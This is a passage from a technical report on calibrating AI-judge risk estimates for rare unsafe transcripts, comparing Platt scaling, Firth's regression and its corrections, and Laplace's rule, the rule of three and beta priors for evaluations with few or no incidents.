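*Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar bias in another small-sample correction. Firth's method fits a logistic curve with a penalty based on Jeffreys' prior, which keeps the parameters finite when the classes separate. In the paper's example, 5 of 100 people without a risk factor have an event, as does 1 of 5 people with it. An ordinary logistic fit gives risks of 5% and 20%, averaging 5.71% across all 105 people. Firth's method gives 5.44% and 25%, averaging 6.38%. Here, the method amounts to adding half an event and half a non-event to each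 group, which pulls both estimates towards 50%.

On the same data, Platt's targets would give 5.3% and 18.3%, with an average of 5.9%. Both methods raise the average, but Firth's also raises the higher risk, while Platt's lowers it because its targets pull both groups' estimates towards a crossover rate of 7.3%. Puhr and colleagues note that the relative bias in the average is largest when there are few events, which is when people turn to Firth's method. Platt's targets have the same problem, but findings about how Firth's method treats high-risk cases do not apply to them.

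In a balanced set the additions and subtractions cancel, so the implied number of incidents is exactly k and the crossover rate is 50%. An enriched set, where a developer has deliberately collected many incidents, can be balanced, like the earlier one with 100 unsafe and 100 safe transcripts. Correcting that set's estimates for a real base rate of 1% divides all odds by 99, which also moves the limits. A flexible fit can then give real conversations any risk from 0.01% to 50.5%, and the crossover rate becomes 1%.

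The enriched set has a much lower floor than 200 randomly chosen transcripts, 0.01% instead of 0.5%, but it also has a lower ceiling. A conversation with a true risk of 90% in real use would get an estimate of 48%. Even when the smoothed targets are close to 0 and 1 on the enriched set, they can therefore make the highest risk estimates much too low after the correction.

### The flagged and unflagged transcripts

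In the original version of the example, the judge flags 4 of the 200 transcripts, including both unsafe ones. The targets in the flagged group are 0.75, 0.75, 0.005 and 0.005, which average 0.3775. Every unflagged transcript has a target of 0.005. Platt's curve matches both averages, with A = −4.79 and B = 5.29.

| Group | Plain labels | Smoothed targets | Implied incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 flagged | 50% | 37.75% | 1.51 |
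| 196 unflagged | 0% | 0.5% | 0.98 |
| All 200 | 1% | 1.245% | 2.49 |

Smoothing lowers the estimated risk of flagged transcripts and raises that of unflagged ones, which narrows the gap between them. The average hardly shows this change, because it rises by only a quarter of a percentage point while the estimate for a flagged transcript falls by more than 12 points.

Laplace's rule, applied separately to each group, would keep the flagged group's estimate at 50%, since (2+1)/(4+2) is one half, and would give the unflagged group 1/198, or 0.505%. The two methods nearly agree on the unflagged group but differ on the flagged group, because Platt's upper target doesn't depend on how many safe transcripts share the score.

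Suppose the developer releases the model and people have a million conversations with it. The judge flags 2% of them, as in the evaluation, and leaves 980,000 unflagged. The smoothed estimate of 0.5% predicts 4,900 incidents among the unflagged conversations. If the true rate for those is 1 in 100,000, about 10 incidents will occur, so the prediction is 500 times too high.

The overall total would not reveal the problem. For the 20,000 flagged conversations, the smoothed estimate predicts 7,550 incidents. If half of those conversations are truly unsafe, there will be 10,000. The errors in the two groups partly cancel, so the prediction for all conversations is 12,450 incidents, compared with a true figure of about 10,010. But if human reviewers stop every incident in the flagged group, only the unflagged conversations matter, and the developer expects 4,900 incidents there instead of 10.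 That could lead to an expensive second round of review or a decision not to release the model.

The evaluation can't show whether 0.5% is too high. If the true unflagged rate were 0.5%, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no incident in 196 unflagged transcripts. In that case 4,900 would be the right prediction, and the plain estimate of zero would be dangerously low. The figure of 1 in 100,000 has to come from other evidence, such as a much larger test or experience with an earlier model. Smoothing gives one value from the wide range consistent with the data, close to one divided by the number of safe transcripts. To bring the floor down to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 100,000 safe transcripts in the calibration set.

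Log loss is a poor way to detect this kind of overstatement. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, stating 0.5% gives an expected loss of 0.0051 per conversation, compared with 0.0001 for stating the true risk. Both scores look excellent, although the 0.5% estimate implies 500 times as many incidents as the true risk.

### When there are no incidents

If none of the n transcripts is unsafe, every transcript has the same target, 1/(n+2), so the fitted curve is flat at that value, with A = 0 and B = ln(n+1). For 200 transcripts, B is 5.30 and the estimated risk is 0.495%.

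A transcript that the judge rated 90% likely to be unsafe gets a calibrated estimate of 0.495%, and so does one that the judge rated at 0.01%. The estimate no longer depends on the judge's rating. Any software that minimizes the loss correctly will give this result, because the loss has only one minimum. Lin and colleagues' starting values already equal the solution in this case, so their search stops before taking a step.

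To learn how fast the risk rises with the score, a developer needs to compare the scores of unsafe and safe transcripts. Here there are no unsafe ones, so the flat curve doesn't show that the judge is uninformative. If the developer reported the curve as calibrated risks for individual transcripts, readers would wrongly conclude that the developer had found all the transcripts equally dangerous.

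Plain labels also fail because, as with separated classes, the loss has no minimum. For any value of A, increasing B brings the loss as close to zero as desired. The software therefore returns tiny probabilities whose order may have nothing to do with danger. Smoothing at least gives a finite, reproducible answer.

The sample can still show that the judge's probabilities are too high overall. If the judge gave each of the 200 transcripts a 10% risk and was calibrated, the chance of no incidents would be less than one in a billion. One could lower the probabilities and keep the judge's ranking by using the judge's log-odds as the score, holding A at −1, and fitting only B to Platt's targets. The fitted probabilities would then add up to 0.99 expected incidents. This changes Platt's method, however, and it assumes that the judge's differences in log-odds between transcripts are correct, which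 a sample without incidents can't confirm.

A flat fit can also occur inside an evaluation that did find incidents. Some calibration software splits the data into parts, fits a separate curve to each part and averages the results. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a part with no positive cases makes the calibration ineffective. If a developer divides 200 transcripts with 2 incidents into five equal parts, at least three parts have no incident. Each of their curves gives every transcript a risk of 1/42, or 2.4%. Those three curves alone add 1.4 percentage points to the average for every new transcript, nearly three times the 0.5% that a single fit gave unflagged transcripts.

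Everything so far assumes that the labels are correct. If an AI judge supplied them, a count of zero may mean that the judge missed the incidents. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined AI judges that look for defects in the work of customer-facing transaction agents. The judge caught about 20% of known defect patterns. In one setting it reported no defects, so the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which rescales the judge's positive verdicts, could not recover the true rate.

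Smoothing can't make up for missed incidents either. Suppose 1% of transcripts are unsafe and a judge has a 20% chance of catching each unsafe one. The judge then has a 67% chance of finding none in 200 transcripts. If it finds none, Platt's targets raise the estimated risk of every transcript from zero to 0.495%, which is still only about half the true rate.

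## Has Platt's amount of smoothing been tested on small and unbalanced data?

In the most direct test, which Pärtel ran on synthetic data, Platt's amount of smoothing was not the best choice in any setting. But at least a third of the training examples were positive in every setting, so the result is weak evidence about evaluations where 1% of transcripts are unsafe. The best evidence for those evaluations comes from research on a related method, Firth's logistic regression.

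### Pärtel's simulations

Pärtel drew the scores of each class from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other. μ ranged from 0.5 (a lot of overlap) to 2 (very little). Training sets contained 10 to 200 positives, with 1, 1.5 or 2 negatives for each positive. For every combination, Pärtel generated 1,000 training sets and fitted the logistic curve with plain labels, with Platt's targets and with fixed amounts of smoothing from 0.002 to 0.2, then used the log loss on 20,000 fresh points to find which amount worked best.

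With 10 examples per class, Platt's targets are 0.917 and 0.083. At μ = 0.5, the average of the 1,000 curves fitted to these targets was much flatter than the true curve, while the average with plain labels was only slightly too steep. This suggests that Platt's targets smooth too much here, but the average doesn't show how much the curves vary. A developer has only one calibration set, and with 20 points, a curve fitted to plain labels can be far too steep on one set and nearly flat on the next. A biased method whose curves vary less can therefore still be closer to the true curve on a typical set.

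"Never optimal" is also a weaker result than it sounds, because the thesis compared Platt's formula with 100 fixed amounts, and one of them was likely to do slightly better, if only by chance. The thesis plots the best amount for each setting, but not how much higher the log loss would have been with Platt's amount. Pärtel also tested only alternatives that smooth both classes equally, whereas Platt's targets smooth the smaller class more when the classes differ in size.

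The best amount of smoothing depended on how much the classes overlapped. Balanced data needed more smoothing when the overlap was greater, but Platt's formulas don't take overlap into account.

Pärtel also concluded that the best amount of smoothing depends on the class ratio, but tested every curve on balanced data. At μ = 0.5, the best amount settled at about 0.012 with equal classes, 0.052 with 1.5 negatives per positive and 0.116 with 2. Every test set had 10,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, even when the training set had twice as many negatives. A curve fitted to the unbalanced set therefore gave probabilities that were too low for the test set, and smoothing both classes equally happened to raise many of them towards 50%.

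A rough calculation, which is not in the thesis, suggests that this mismatch explains nearly all of the effect. With unlimited training data containing two negatives per positive, the best amount of smoothing would be about 0.11 for a balanced test set and zero for a test set with the same class ratio as the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that unbalanced data need more smoothing.

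### Firth's pseudo-observations

Statisticians have tested Firth's method much more thoroughly. Puhr and colleagues explain that its penalty amounts to adding imaginary cases to the data. Each real case i gets two pseudo-observations with the same score, one an incident and one safe, and each has weight h_i/2. The number h_i is the case's leverage, which measures how strongly its own label affects the curve at that score. The fitted probabilities p_i satisfy

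Σ (y_i − p_i + h_i(1/2 − p_i)) x_i = 0,

where y_i is the label, and the equation must hold both with x_i equal to the score and with x_i equal to 1. Without the h_i term, this would be the ordinary fit.

The leverages add up to the number of parameters. Platt's curve has two, so Firth's method would add one imaginary incident and one imaginary safe case in total, the same as Laplace's rule. Firth's method spreads them over the scores, with more weight on cases that have high leverage. It also counts the real incidents in full, while Platt's targets take weight away from them.

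In the earlier example from Puhr and colleagues, with 105 people, Firth's method adds half a case to each of the four groups.

| | Without risk factor | With risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| No event | 95 + 0.5 | 4 + 0.5 |
| Event | 5 + 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 |
| Estimated risk | 5.5/101 = 5.4% | 1.5/6 = 25% |

These additions raise the average risk from 5.71% to 6.38%, which is too high by about 12% of its proper value.

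Puhr and colleagues simulated 45 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each. The datasets had ten explanatory variables, 500 to 3,000 cases and event rates from 1% to 10%, and the expected number of events was always above 20. Firth's method overestimated the average risk by up to 19.4%. In one set of scenarios with 3,000 cases and a 1% event rate, the overestimate was 17.9%. One would expect this, because the pseudo-observations for a curve with eleven parameters add 5.5 imaginary events to about 30 real ones.

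### Correcting the intercept

Puhr and colleagues propose a simple repair called FLIC, for Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction. It has four steps:

1. Fit the curve with Firth's method.
2. For each case, calculate the log-odds without the intercept, which is the constant term.
3. Hold those values fixed and fit a new intercept to the real labels by ordinary maximum likelihood.
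4. Use the new intercept with the old slopes.

Step 3 makes the average prediction equal the observed event rate. In the example, Firth's method estimates that the odds of an event are 5.8 times as high for people with the risk factor as for people without it. FLIC keeps that ratio but lowers both predicted risks, to 4.9% without the risk factor and 22.8% with it, so that the average prediction across everyone is 5.71%.

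A second repair, FLAC, adds a variable that marks which observations are imaginary. That variable can then account for their high event rate, which would otherwise raise everyone's estimated risk. In the example, FLAC gives estimates of 5.2% and 16.8%, and the average estimate is again 5.71%.

The simulations also included ridge regression, which penalises large slopes but not the intercept. The next table gives results for 3,000 cases, a 1% event rate and moderate effects of mixed sign. The error is the root mean square difference between estimated and true risks. A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

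| Method | Average overestimate, percentage points | Error, percentage points | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Firth | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| FLIC | 0 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| FLAC | 0 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Ridge | 0 | 0.60 | 1.35 |

Across the 45 scenarios, FLIC reduced the error of Firth's predictions by up to 16%, and FLAC reduced it by up to 23%. Ridge regression had the lowest error in 44 scenarios, although it overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Platt's targets have the same pattern of bias, so the ridge result is some evidence in their favour. It shows that flattening a curve can make individual predictions more accurate even though it biases both ends.

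The evidence is indirect, though. A curve with ten slopes overfits much more than a curve with one, so flattening can help it more. Unlike Platt's smoothing, ridge regression also sets the strength of its penalty from the data and leaves the average prediction unchanged.

A developer could borrow FLIC's idea to give Platt scaling the same correct average, by fitting A and B to the smoothed targets, keeping A, and then refitting B on the raw labels. Puhr and colleagues did not test this combination. The following estimates, calculated for this report, apply it and Firth's method to the 200 transcripts with 4 flagged and 2 unsafe.

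| Fit | 4 flagged | 196 unflagged | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| Platt's targets | 37.75% | 0.50% | 1.245% |
| Platt's targets, B refitted | 31.4% | 0.38% | 1% |
| Firth | 50% | 0.25% | 1.249% |
| FLIC | 41.3% | 0.18% | 1% |

Refitting B corrects the average by lowering every estimate. That improves the unflagged group's estimate if its true risk is tiny, but it moves the flagged group's estimate another 6 points below the observed 50%. Firth's method and Platt's targets both imply about 2.5 incidents in total, yet their estimates for flagged transcripts differ by 12 points. A correct average therefore doesn't guarantee good estimates for the transcripts a reviewer cares about most.

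The repair fails when there are no incidents. The refitted probabilities must add up to the number of observed incidents, which is zero, so B grows without limit and every estimate returns to 0%. The developer would have to get a positive total for the probabilities to match from something other than the raw labels.

### The case for estimating too high

Puhr and colleagues treat the upward shift in the average as a defect. But King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, argued that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events, and that a moderate upward bias is worth accepting for smaller errors. They were political scientists studying events such as wars. In one of their datasets, pairs of countries were at war in only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly records.

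Part of their argument concerns the fitted coefficients. With many safe cases and few events, the data show clearly how high the scores of safe cases can go, but not how low the scores of events can go. The lowest score among five observed events is usually higher than the lowest score that events can have. The fitted boundary between the classes therefore tends to lie too far towards the events, which makes their probability too low. For a simplified curve with a known slope of 1, King and Zeng approximate the bias in the intercept as

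(π − 0.5)/(n π(1 − π)),

where π is the average risk and n is the number of cases. For 200 transcripts with an average risk of 1%, this is about −0.25, which makes the estimated odds 22% too low. (The approximation is rough with so few incidents.)

This is consistent with the fact that an ordinary logistic fit reproduces the observed event rate exactly, because an estimate can have the right average as a probability and still be too low on average as log-odds. Suppose two evaluations of 200 transcripts each find 1 and 3 incidents. The rates are 0.5% and 1.5%, which average 1%. The corresponding log-odds are −5.29 and −4.18, and their average converts back to a risk of only 0.87%.

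The other part of the argument is that the coefficients are uncertain, even if we accept them as estimates. Suppose a transcript's log-odds are equally likely to be −5.6 or −3.6. The middle value, −4.6, corresponds to a risk of 1%, but the two possible risks are 0.37% and 2.66%, which average 1.5%. A developer who reports the risk at the middle value therefore reports too low a number for someone who is uncertain about the coefficients.

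King and Zeng therefore correct the coefficients first, then add an amount to the estimated risk. This amount grows with the uncertainty and is positive for risks below 50%. They note that their coefficient correction gives nearly the same answers as Firth's method. When there is no score to distinguish the cases, their final estimate is close to that of Laplace's rule. For 2 incidents in 200, Firth's method alone gives the Jeffreys estimate, 1.244%. Adding (0.5 − 0.01244)/200, or 0.244 percentage points, brings it to 1.488%, compared with 1.485% from Laplace's rule.

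Their main simulation had 1,000 cases, one explanatory variable and events in about 2.8% of cases. The upward-biased estimate had the lowest error. They also considered an estimator that subtracts the further amount, which makes the probabilities approximately unbiased, but they recommended the biased version "in the vast majority of applications".

Puhr and colleagues could not confirm this. In their scenarios, King and Zeng's preferred estimator had the largest error in almost every setting, and its bias in the average risk was exactly twice that of Firth's method. In real data on 440 heart operations, 16 of which led to complications where surgeons had inserted a tube, its estimate of the average risk was 30% above the observed rate, compared with 15% for Firth's method. They cautioned that the ranking depends strongly on the setting, since the biased estimator did better than the unbiased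 one in a spot check with balanced data.

King and Zeng's simulation is closer to Platt scaling because it has a single explanatory variable. But the improvement was mainly at high values of that variable, where events are more likely. At low values, all three estimators had about the same error, so the simulation gives little support for raising the estimated risk of transcripts that already look safe. Its datasets also had about 28 events each, not 2.

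King and Zeng wrote that the unbiased estimator might be preferable in one situation, when many small studies are combined, because an upward bias doesn't average out.

### Newer comparisons of calibration methods

Platt scaling has a good reputation for small datasets. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024), a paper on estimating causal effects, calls it particularly useful when the sample is small. The version it describes uses ordinary maximum likelihood, so the reputation doesn't depend on the smoothed targets. Platt scaling suits small samples because its two-parameter curve overfits less easily than a more flexible one.

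The mathematical guarantees are for large samples. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that Platt scaling becomes calibrated, in the model it studies, as the held-out dataset grows, which doesn't help in choosing targets when there are only two incidents.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data but none on language models. Platt's curve applied to log-odds was among the three best methods for two-class problems, while the same curve applied to raw probabilities made predictions worse on the largest group of datasets. The raw-probability version came from scikit-learn, whose sigmoid calibration uses Platt's targets, and the log-odds version came from another library, so the comparison can't separate any effect of the targets from the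 effect of the input scale.

In that largest group, no method was consistently better than leaving the probabilities uncorrected. A developer with little calibration data should therefore compare any correction with no correction.

*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) groups 104 two-class datasets by the number of calibration examples and compares logistic curves with one, two and three parameters. The three did about equally well when there were few examples, and the three-parameter curve did better when there were more. The comparison doesn't test the amount of smoothing, because it varies the shape of the curve and not the targets.

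The closest modern test of smoothing is in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025). It uses temperature scaling. If a classifier gets every calibration example right, the fitted multiplier can grow without limit, just as the slope of Platt's curve does when the classes separate. The paper prevents certainty by mixing the calibrated probability g with 50%:

N/(N+1) × g + 1/(N+1) × 0.5,

where N is the number of calibration examples. The authors found a small benefit for log loss.

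This is much weaker than Platt's smoothing. With 200 examples, it moves each probability 0.5% of the way towards 50%, so a risk of 0% becomes 0.25%. If 2 of the 200 examples are incidents, Platt's targets move an estimate from a flexible fit 25.5% of the way towards 1.96%. A small benefit from the weaker smoothing is not evidence that Platt's would help.

Even a single parameter can be hard to estimate from a small sample. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fits a separate temperature, a number that divides the log-odds, for each type of decision that a model called Laya makes. For a type with 25 examples, repeatedly resampling the data and refitting the temperature gave a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.88. For a choice between two options, a stated probability of 10% would become 7.6% at a temperature of 0.88 and 0.002% at 0.20. Smoothing can keep a fitted parameter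 from becoming infinite, but it can't supply the information needed to choose between those two probabilities.

Of these studies, only Pärtel's thesis compares Platt's targets with plain labels while keeping everything else the same. None of them tests the targets on AI incidents.

### An exact calculation for four flagged transcripts

The example with 200 transcripts is small enough to work out how the methods would perform over many repeated evaluations. The calculation below is original and assumes that the judge always flags 4 transcripts and that all 196 unflagged ones are safe. The number of flagged transcripts that are unsafe varies by chance from 0 to 4. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimate, in percentage points, for different values of a flagged transcript's true risk.

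| True risk when flagged | Plain labels | Platt's targets | Firth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 22.9 | 19.6 | 18.8 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| 90% | 15.0 | 21.0 | 14.4 |

Platt's targets do best when most flags are false alarms, because they pull the estimate down towards a crossover rate of a few percent, which is then close to the truth. When most flagged transcripts are unsafe, the same pull makes the estimate worse than plain labels would. Firth's method pulls the flagged group towards 50% instead, so it does better for mid-range risks and, by a small margin, at 90%.

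The better method therefore depends on how reliable the judge's flags are, and four flagged transcripts are too few to determine that. A developer who knows from earlier evaluations that about 90% of this judge's flags are correct has a reason not to use Platt's targets. If about 5% are correct, the targets are a reasonable choice for the flagged group.

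## What does Laplace's rule say when an evaluation finds no incidents, or only a few?

The best method for the four flagged transcripts depended on how reliable the judge's flags were, but a developer who only wants the base rate can ignore the flags. Laplace's rule, which Platt applied inside each class, estimates that rate as (k+1)/(n+2) from k incidents in n tests. Calculations below without a named source are original.

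### The average error

Suppose every test has the same probability p of an incident, independently of the others. Over many repetitions of the evaluation, the number of incidents averages np, so Laplace's estimate averages (np+1)/(n+2). Its average error is

(np + 1)/(n + 2) − p = (1 − 2p)/(n + 2).

On average, Laplace's rule overestimates the rate of rare incidents by about 1/(n+2), where n is the number of tests, however rare the incidents are. With 200 tests, that is about half a percentage point. An error of that size hardly matters if the true rate is 20%, but if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the estimate averages 0.505%, about fifty times the true rate. With 10,000 tests the average estimate is still twice the true rate, and getting it within 10% takes about 100,000.

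The raw rate k/n is correct on average, and when incidents are rare it is also usually closer to the true rate than Laplace's rule is. Laplace's rule has the smaller mean squared error only if the true rate p satisfies p(1−p) > n/(8n+4), which puts p between roughly 15% and 85%. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and 200 tests, the root mean square error is 0.50 percentage points for Laplace's rule and 0.07 for the raw rate.

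So accuracy in this sense is no reason to use the rule for rare incidents. The rule does keep the log loss finite when an evaluation finds no incidents, but so would any positive estimate, and there is no special reason to think 1/(n+2) is the right one.

### A clean result from a riskier model

The rule can also give too low an estimate. A model with a true rate of 1.2% has a 9% chance (0.988 to the 200th power) of getting through 200 tests without an incident. The developer then calculates 1/202, or 0.495%, which is less than half the true rate.

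On average, the rule overstates a true rate of 1.2% too, because its estimates across all possible results average 1.68%. But a developer whose one evaluation found no incidents can't rely on that average, because the estimate after zero incidents is 0.495% for every model, whether its true rate is 1.2% or 1 in 10,000.

The clean result does count against the higher rate, because it has only a 9% chance of occurring at a rate of 1.2%, compared with 98.0% at 1 in 10,000. But it hardly distinguishes 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, where the chance is 99.8%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point about tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a model passes 520 prompts, the number in a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, the odds that its harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall only to 0.77 times their previous value. But 520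 prompts are enough to detect a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass them all only 0.5% of the time.

### The rule of three

A developer who wants a cautious figure can ask how high the rate could be before a clean result became surprising. Setting the chance of a clean result, (1−p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 200 tests with no incidents, the exact bound is 1.49% and the shortcut gives 1.5%. A model with an incident rate above 1.49% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 200.

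According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 clean trials put the bound below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials.

Whether a bound is low enough depends on the tolerance the evaluators set. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, found no false admissions among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. That passed, because the tolerance fixed beforehand was 20%. With a tolerance of 10%, the same clean record would have failed. (For samples this small, 3/n is slightly too high. Browne and Eddings, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002), discuss alternatives, including Browne's 3/(n+1.7), which gives 13.8% here.)

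When n tests produce no incidents, Laplace's estimate of the incident rate is about 1/n. This is about a third of the 95% upper confidence bound, so it is too low to serve as that bound. After 200 clean tests, for example, the estimate is 0.495%. A model with exactly that true rate would have a 37% chance of passing all 200 tests, so as an upper bound the estimate has only 63% confidence. If a safety policy requires 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the developer needs 598 clean tests, although Laplace's estimate falls below 0.5% after 199.

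The opposite mistake is to use the bound as the best estimate in a further calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects 1 baby in 250,000. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a chance below 2% that she had the disorder. Using the paper's preferred estimate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%. The seemingly cautious choice of a high false-positive rate therefore makes the illness look less likely.

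Using the upper bound to be safe can also give a reviewer less reason to read a transcript that an AI judge has flagged. Suppose a judge raised no false alarms on 200 safe transcripts and catches 80% of unsafe ones, and that 1 transcript in 1,000 is unsafe in real use. If we use the 1.49% bound as the judge's false-alarm rate, a flag has a 5% chance of being correct. If we use Laplace's estimate, the chance is 14%.

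### Other priors for the same record

Laplace's rule comes from a uniform prior, which is Beta(1, 1) in the family of beta distributions. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has a density proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) (1−*p*)^(*b*−1) and a mean of *a*/(*a*+*b*). After *k* incidents in *n* tests, it becomes Beta(*a*+*k*, *b*+*n*−*k*), so the prior acts like an earlier record of *a* incidents in *a*+*b* cases. The Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5), and *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3). The last two rows of the table show priors for developers who expected a rate of around 1% or 0.1% before testing.

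| Prior | Mean after 0 of 200 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.50% | 1.48% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.25% | 0.95% |
| Kerman, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.17% | 0.73% |
| Informed, Beta(1, 99) | 0.33% | 1.00% |
| Informed, Beta(1, 999) | 0.08% | 0.25% |

The first three priors are all meant for people who know little, but after 200 clean tests their means differ by a factor of three. By then only the shape of the prior near zero matters. The density near zero is roughly proportional to p^(a−1), so rates between 0.1% and 1% get about 10^a times as much probability as rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. That factor is ten for the uniform prior and about three for Jeffreys. The tests can't show which prior is right, because a model with a rate of 0.05% passes all 200 about 90% of the time and one with a rate of 0.005% passes them all about 99% of the time.

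The uniform prior is hard to believe for a safety-trained model. Over 200 trials, it makes every total from 0 to 200 incidents equally likely, so a developer who believed it would expect 100 incidents on average and a 1 in 201 chance of seeing none.

An informed prior needs as much scrutiny. Winkler and colleagues describe a new contrast agent for X-rays, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The old agent had caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. They suppose that a doctor expects the same average risk from the new agent and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. The Beta prior that fits these two judgements has a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%.

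Both judgements sound reasonable, but the fitted prior also implies one the doctor never made, that the new agent had about a 66% probability of carrying a risk below one in a million before anyone had tried it. This happens because a is so close to zero, which concentrates probability at extremely small rates. A developer who fits a prior to an earlier model's record should therefore check what it implies about rates far below that record, because a clean evaluation can't test them.

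### The dispute over zero events

Statisticians have argued for decades about which prior to use when there is no particular information. Geisser (1984), in *On Prior Distributions for Binary Trials*, defended the uniform (Bayes–Laplace) prior by arguing that an impartial person should first choose a reasonable distribution for the observable outcomes, then derive the prior on the unobservable rate from it. Treating every possible number of successes as equally likely leads to the uniform prior.

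Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, examined the case of zero events. Kerman reports that they criticised priors with a below 1, especially those with a near zero, because the prior can affect the result too much. In an extreme example, a single clean test under a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior gives an 87% probability that the rate is below one in a million.

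*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), a later paper by the same three authors, compared the common default priors with the rule of three. Only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agreed with it, and Tuyl and colleagues again supported the uniform prior. In the table, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% limit of 0.95%, while the rule of three gives 1.5%.

The argument later extended to evaluations with more than two outcomes, such as transcripts sorted by type of harm. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, looked for a single prior that would work reasonably well for every quantity of interest. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, replied that such a prior is inadequate when some counts are zero and that there is no need to abandon the uniform prior.

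Kerman objects to the uniform prior because it pushes estimates of rare events upward. With 1 event in 40 trials, it gives a 73% probability that the true rate is above the observed 2.5%. That probability is 57% under the Jeffreys prior and 51% under Beta(1/3, 1/3), which is close to the even split Kerman regards as neutral. The effect persists in large samples if there is still only one event. But the argument applies only when there is at least one event. With none, the observed rate is zero and the true rate can't be below it, so an even split is impossible. Kerman accepts that in this case the prior alone determines where the limits fall, relative to the sample size.

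Winkler and colleagues rejected the search for a default prior. They argued that supposedly uninformative priors do contain information, since they give such different answers, and that people should say what they actually believe. Eddings proposed reporting the likelihood, which needs no prior. If 200 tests find no incidents, that result is one-eighth as probable under an incident rate of 1.03% as under a rate of zero, and one thirty-second as probable under a rate of 1.72%. Winkler agreed that the likelihood is worth reporting but replied that people usually have to make a decision, for which they need a probability. Browne wanted a better shortcut for tiny samples, but Winkler and colleagues answered that people with small samples have an obligation to think hard about the prior.

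There had been no ties in 50 US presidential elections, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/52 for a tie in the next one. Gelman (2005) preferred to add other data by modeling how often a state comes within 10,000 votes of a tie.

The two camps mostly want different things from a prior. The uniform prior is defensible for setting an upper limit, because its limit matches one calculated without a prior, but its mean may still be a poor estimate of a rare risk. Switching to the Jeffreys prior only halves the mean, which helps little if the estimate is fifty times too high.

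A developer can avoid choosing one exact prior by working backwards from the release decision. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes asking an expert only whether certain borderline priors are plausible. Suppose the developer will release a model if its estimated incident rate is below 0.1%. With a Beta(1, b) prior and 200 clean tests, the estimate is 1/(b+201), which is below 0.1% only if b is above 799. The developer then asks the expert whether the evidence for safety before the tests was at least as strong as a record of one incident in 800 cases. If it was clearly weaker, 200 clean tests aren't enough to justify release.

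### How likely is an incident in future use?

People deciding about a release often want to know whether an incident will happen at all. If the rate is p, the chance of no incident in m more cases is (1−p)^m. After n clean tests the uniform prior gives p a density of (n+1)(1−p)^n. Averaging the first expression over the second gives

∫ (n+1)(1−p)^(n+m) dp = (n+1)/(n+m+1),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The chance of at least one incident is therefore m/(n+m+1). After 200 clean tests it is 4.7% for the next 10 cases and 50% for the next 200. Under this prior, a clean record of any length gives about even odds that an equally long run to come will contain an incident.

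After 200 cases with no incidents, the Jeffreys prior gives a 29% chance of at least one incident in the next 200. For a Beta(a, b) prior with small a and b, the chance of at least one incident in the next m cases, after n cases with none, is close to 1 − (n/(n+m))^a. When n = m, this is one half for a = 1 (Laplace's rule) and 1 − √0.5 for a = 0.5 (the Jeffreys prior). The Beta(1, 999) prior, which has a large b, gives 14% for the same 200 cases.

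A third answer, 63%, comes from putting Laplace's estimate into the formula for a known rate, 1 − (1 − 1/202)^200. This uses the same prior as the 50% answer but ignores the uncertainty about p. For example, suppose the rate is equally likely to be zero or 0.99%, which still averages 0.495%. If it is zero, there will be no incident, and if it is 0.99%, the chance of at least one in 200 cases is 86%, so the overall chance is 43%. Treating the rate as exactly 0.495% would again give 63%. Uncertainty about the rate lowers the chance of seeing any incident because the expected incidents are concentrated in the scenarios where the rate is high.

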